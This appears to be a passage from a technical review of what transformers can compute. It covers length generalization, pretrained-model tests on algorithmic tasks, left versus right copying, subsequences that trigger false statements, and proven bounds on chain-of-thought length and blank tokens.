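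The models that needed both heads sorted longer lists almost perfectly, but the one-head models failed on them. The likely reason is that neighboring numbers in a longer sorted list are closer together. With 32 numbers between 1 and 512, the average gap is about 15.5, but with 256 numbers it is only about 2. The one-head models also failed on short lists of consecutive integers, where every gap is 1. Such lists almost never occur in random training data, so these mistakes hardly affected the loss.

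In models that used both heads, the first head could often handle small gaps by itself, while the second handled large ones. For gaps in between, the first head seems to give the second an upper limit for the next number. When the researchers forced the first head to attend to a particular number, the second usually picked a number between the current one and the forced one. The second head attended most strongly to the correct next number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

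The idealized learner of Huang and colleagues would have avoided the one-head models' mistake, because it checks models on every input up to the training length, including lists of consecutive numbers, and rejects any model that gets one wrong. Ordinary training uses a random sample of inputs, and a flawed method can get all of them right.

Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of model to find the smallest number in a list, and both types of solution appeared again. This time, the models that relied on one head generalized better to longer lists than those that used more of the network.

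## Pretrained language models and written-out reasoning

The transformers in the previous section each learned one task from examples. A large language model learns to continue text, and a user then gives it the task and the pattern in a prompt. Its success therefore depends on what it has learned from text as well as on its architecture.

### Tests of pretrained models

Altabaa and colleagues tested five pretrained models on most of their tasks: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They switched off reasoning, the intermediate text that many such models write before they answer, because the seven theories describe a model that answers at once. Each prompt contained a written description of the task, three solved examples of size 12 and a new input of size 8 to 128. They counted a task as easy if at least one model passed at size 128. They also ran GPT-5 with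 medium reasoning effort on the same prompts.

| Task | Small transformers trained on it, size 256 | Pretrained models without reasoning, size 128 | GPT-5 with reasoning, size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are all bits 1? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is a given edge in the graph? | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | no | yes |
| Return the token at a given position | yes | no | yes |
| One look-up | yes | no | yes |
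| Two or three look-ups | no | no | yes |
| Parity | no | no | yes |
| Are two nodes connected? | no | no | yes |
| Binary addition | no | no | no |

Without reasoning, the pretrained models succeeded robustly only where detecting a single item was enough, such as one 0 among the 1s or one edge in a list. They had some success with majority and with finding a given position, but only on short inputs.

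Transformers with four layers learned both tasks, so the architecture cannot explain these two failures. The form of the input may be part of the reason. In the small models, every position number had its own token, so training could give each one a fixed meaning, whereas a language model has to connect a numeral in the prompt with a place in a list. Altabaa and colleagues also point to training data and to the effects of learning many tasks at once.

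With reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks. The exceptions were brackets, binary addition and checking whether the bits at three given positions are all 1. In the bracket task, the model had to list every permitted next symbol after every prefix, and the researchers suspect this format caused the failures. On addition, 3% to 25% of responses ran out of tokens.

C-RASP correctly predicted 12 of the 17 results obtained without written-out reasoning, the star-free theory predicted 11, and the others predicted 8 or fewer. Predicting "hard" every time would have been correct for 15. None of the tasks is a subsequence test, so the results are not direct evidence about a…b…c.

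Language models make more errors on longer chains of facts, even in short prompts. *NeedleChain* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and three Qwen models. All were nearly perfect at the usual test of finding separate statements in a text. When the statements formed a chain, accuracy began to fall beyond 10 statements and was no longer high at 50, even though the text had only about 500 tokens. Companies have since released much stronger models, so these figures are a poor guide to current performance.

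### Looking to the right and to the left

An induction head returns the token to the right of an earlier match. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared this with returning the token to the left. For the query 3 in the string k 3 p 7 m, the token to the right is p and the token to the left is k.

The two tasks are equally hard in theory. Induction and anti-induction heads both use a first layer that stores the previous token at every position. The anti-induction head then looks for the query token itself and copies the previous token stored there. Both tasks can be written as programs in the extended form of C-RASP for which Huang and colleagues guarantee length generalization.

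The theory does predict a difference when the query token occurs several times. A C-RASP program can retrieve the neighbour of the first occurrence, because each position can check whether its token has appeared before. No such program can retrieve the neighbour of the last occurrence, because it could also be used to solve the test for the last letter other than e, which C-RASP cannot express.

The tests covered Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion, on strings of 10 to 50 letters and digits. Every model did better on the right than on the left, at every length and with every prompt. The gap remained when the prompt contained only examples, so words such as "right" and "left" did not cause it. When the query token was repeated, the models did poorly even with its first occurrence, which should be the easier case.

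Fine-tuning (further training on the task itself) removed most of the left–right gap. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. Accuracy stayed perfect in both directions on every task with a program and fell in both directions on the tasks without one. These results come from one fairly old model and include only runs whose training loss reached zero.

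The gap probably comes from the models' training text, where continuing a repeated phrase is useful far more often than reciting it backwards. Veitsman and colleagues found that disabling the induction heads ruined forward copying and hardly affected backward copying. Disabling the anti-induction heads had the opposite effect. Fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads.

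The extended C-RASP also has no program for copying text with repeated tokens, but the pretrained models copied such strings almost perfectly up to length 50. They made errors in random "lorem ipsum" paragraphs of about 500 tokens. The errors almost always began after a token that was followed by different tokens elsewhere in the paragraph, so looking up that token alone could not determine what came next. The models copied passages from new research papers perfectly, presumably because the meaning of the text helped.

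### Subsequences that trigger false statements

A pretrained model also responds to patterns that nobody asked it to detect. Sun and colleagues, whose Elton John example appeared at the start, measure how strongly a subsequence s in the prompt is associated with a subsequence o in the answer:

Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o in the answer, given s in the prompt) / P(o in the answer) ]

If "ton John" appeared in 0.1% of all answers but in 10% of answers to prompts containing "Lion", "King" and "El" in that order, the ratio would be 100 and Ψ about 4.6. Under an independence assumption, the associations of all the subsequences in a prompt add up. The model then produces a false statement when the total association with the false continuation exceeds the total with the true one.

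A transformer can represent such patterns. Sun and colleagues extend their lemma about ordered pairs to prove that l layers can represent a chosen set of subsequences of fewer than 2ˡ tokens, with each subsequence given its own nearly independent direction in the vector.

To find what triggers an error, their method creates 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones, and records which variants still produce the error. It then builds a subsequence one token at a time, keeping the 20 best candidates at each step. To check the result, the researchers place the subsequence in new text, which may be random tokens or sentences written by another model, and count how often the same error occurs.

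When the method's subsequences were half as long as the prompt, they reproduced the error in 46.5% of cases for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The best competing method, which selected the tokens with the most attention, reproduced it in 19.8%. For the smaller Olmo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%. Part of this advantage comes from the method's design, because it searches for tokens that reproduce an error in varied contexts, while its competitors rate tokens within a single prompt.

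In one case, GPT-4o received a link to a research paper but summarized a different, famous paper about a training method called Adam. Fragments of the link were enough to make the model bring up Adam again, even when all the other tokens were random.

Olmo's training data are public, so Sun and colleagues could look for the source of the associations. For each trigger, they calculated what share of the training documents containing it also contained the false output. This share correlated at 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the error. The tests change the text around the trigger but keep its tokens in the same order, so they do not show how much token order matters.

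### Writing down a partial result

When a language model writes a token, that token becomes part of the input for the next one. A chain of thought uses this to store intermediate results. To test for a…b…c, the model can go through the string and write, for each letter, how many symbols of the pattern have occurred in order so far:

| Letter | b | a | c | b | c | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
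| Written number | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Each new number depends only on the previous number and the next letter, which an attention head can find by its position, so a pattern of a hundred symbols needs no more layers than a pattern of three. The method works for any finite automaton, because the model can write down the automaton's state after each symbol. For parity, the state is a single bit, and for the string 1 0 1 1 the model writes 1 1 0 1.

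For a…b…c, one intermediate token is enough, even with a single layer. As in the one-layer test for order, two heads can find the first a, at position p, and the last c, at position q. If p < q, the model writes a token that names both positions; otherwise it answers "no". The new token then supplies the query for the next step, in which a head gives a b at position j the score

(j − p)(q − j) = −j² + (p + q)j − pq

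This is a dot product of (j², j, 1) with (−1, p + q, −pq), and it is positive exactly when the b lies between the a and the c. In the string above, p is 2 and q is 5. The b at position 4 scores 2 and the b at position 1 scores −4, so the answer is "yes". All other letters can have negative scores, and the written token can have a score of 1/2, so that the written token receives the attention if no b lies between the a and the c.

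In the game between Alice and Bob, the written token corresponds to the message that Bob was not allowed to send. The construction needs about n² different tokens, one for each pair of positions. A model that wrote p and q as separate tokens would need another layer to combine them.

### What more steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, relate the number of intermediate tokens to standard classes of problems. For an input of length n, they prove the following:

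| Intermediate tokens | What transformers can recognize |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | only problems that a computer can solve with about log n bits of memory |
| about n | all regular languages, but only context-sensitive ones |
| any polynomial in n | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time (P) |

The constructions behind the last two rows simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a general computer, with one written token for each step of the machine. To retrieve what the machine last wrote in a cell of its tape, an attention head has to match cell numbers computed at different positions. This is difficult because uniform attention provides these numbers only as averages, so the number 3 appears as 3/5 at position 5 and as 3/10 at position 10.

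Layer normalization removes the difference. At position i, the model forms the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) for the number x and rescales it to length 1. This cancels the factor 1/i, so x = 3 gives (3, 1, −3, −1)/√20 at every position. Two such vectors have a dot product of 1 exactly when their numbers are equal.

The constructions assume a strict causal mask, about log n bits of precision, heads that divide their attention equally among the highest-scoring positions, and a form of layer normalization that can act on selected coordinates. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem for which about log n tokens would help. A chain of log n look-ups is a natural candidate, since a model can write down each result and start the next look-up from it.

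Intermediate tokens can also make a task easier to learn. The parity of a string depends on every bit, but each step of the written chain depends on only two. Hahn and Rofin found that the loss minima are much less sharp when a model learns parity with such a chain.

### How many steps a task needs

The chain of thought for parity is as long as the input. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang et al., 2025) proves that it cannot be much shorter if every head attends to a single position. Regular languages in AC⁰, such as the strings that contain a, b and c in that order, need no intermediate tokens, and all other regular languages need a number proportional to the input length.

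The proof fixes a small share of the input letters, chosen to attract the heads' attention, so that every vector in the model depends on only a limited number of the remaining letters. Each written token therefore depends on few letters, and fixing those too determines the token. If the chain is much shorter than the input, this determines the whole chain and the answer while most letters are still free. The parity of a bit string is not determined until every bit is known, so a chain this short cannot compute it.

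*Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves that majority, triple matching and graph connectivity all need chains of thought that grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. The proof applies the information limits of the BAPO model to each new token in the chain. It uses pairs of inputs that have different answers but look identical to the model at every step, so the model writes the same chain for both. Following k look-ups in sequence needs at most k tokens.

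The bounds depend on the model of attention, as a comparison of three tasks shows:

| Task | Hard attention | BAPO | Soft attention with about log n bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| a…b…c | no steps | no steps | no steps |
| Parity | at least proportional to n | no steps | no steps |
| Majority | at least proportional to n | at least proportional to n | no steps |

(The proof for hard attention covers majority too, because fixing a tenth of the bits does not decide which symbol is more common.) With suitable weights, an ordinary transformer can solve all three tasks without intermediate tokens. The bounds could still describe trained models, because training often fails to find such weights. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic model of attention allows short chains that training can find.

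The experiments fit the idea that reasoning chains have to grow with the input. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers to compute the parity of up to 500 bits using shortened chains. The models still succeeded when the chain contained only every second or third intermediate result, but not when it left out many more.

Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on majority, triple matching and connectivity, with inputs of size 5 to 101. Without reasoning, its accuracy soon dropped to chance as inputs grew. With reasoning, its accuracy was nearly perfect, and it used reasoning tokens roughly in proportion to input size. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for majority and triple matching at size 101, yet its accuracy on majority fell to about 75%.

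The researchers then turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked it to reason in its visible answer, within a word limit. For triple matching and connectivity at the largest size, 50 or 100 words closed only part of the gap, while 200 gave nearly perfect accuracy. For triple matching, the model often took each number in turn and worked out which third number would complete the sum, as in the chain that Tomlinson and colleagues constructed for their proof. On majority, it often refused to count step by step or jumped to a wrong total. A model may therefore fail to use a simple chain even when the prompt describes it.

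### Blank tokens and inverse permutation

Extra tokens can help even if they contain no intermediate results, because each one gives the model another position at which to compute. Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025), in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, study a task in which the model has to restore the order of a shuffled string. The input is a list of numbers followed by the string, such as

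3 1 2 c a b

According to the numbers, c goes third, a first and b second, so the restored string is a b c. The model has to produce it in a single pass, with one letter at each of three consecutive input positions.

With a causal mask, no number of layers is enough. The position that holds the c would have to output an a, but the a comes later and is invisible from there. Every shuffle other than the trivial one moves some letter to an earlier place, so the problem always arises. Two layers can do the task without the mask. They can also do it with the mask if the input ends with as many blank scratch tokens as the string has letters:

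3 1 2 c a b _ _ _

The model can see all the letters from the blanks. At the first blank, it can find the 1 in second place in the list of numbers and then copy the second letter of the string, which is "a".

Alur and colleagues prove this for a simplified transformer without MLPs. They suggest that reasoning tokens may help language models in the same way, whatever the tokens contain. But the impossibility result depends on where the answer has to appear. It does not apply to a language model that writes the restored string after the input, because each new token can attend to the whole input.

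Blanks cannot replace a written chain in general, because the model processes them all at once. Amiri and colleagues prove that a hard-attention transformer cannot compute parity with any polynomial number of blanks, although it can with a chain of n meaningful tokens. In their experiments with ordinary transformers, blanks helped much less than written results, even when blanks far outnumbered input bits. Svete and colleagues show that a transformer padded with blanks gains sequential steps if it applies the same layers repeatedly. If the number of repetitions is proportional to log n, it can compute everything that circuits of depth log n can.
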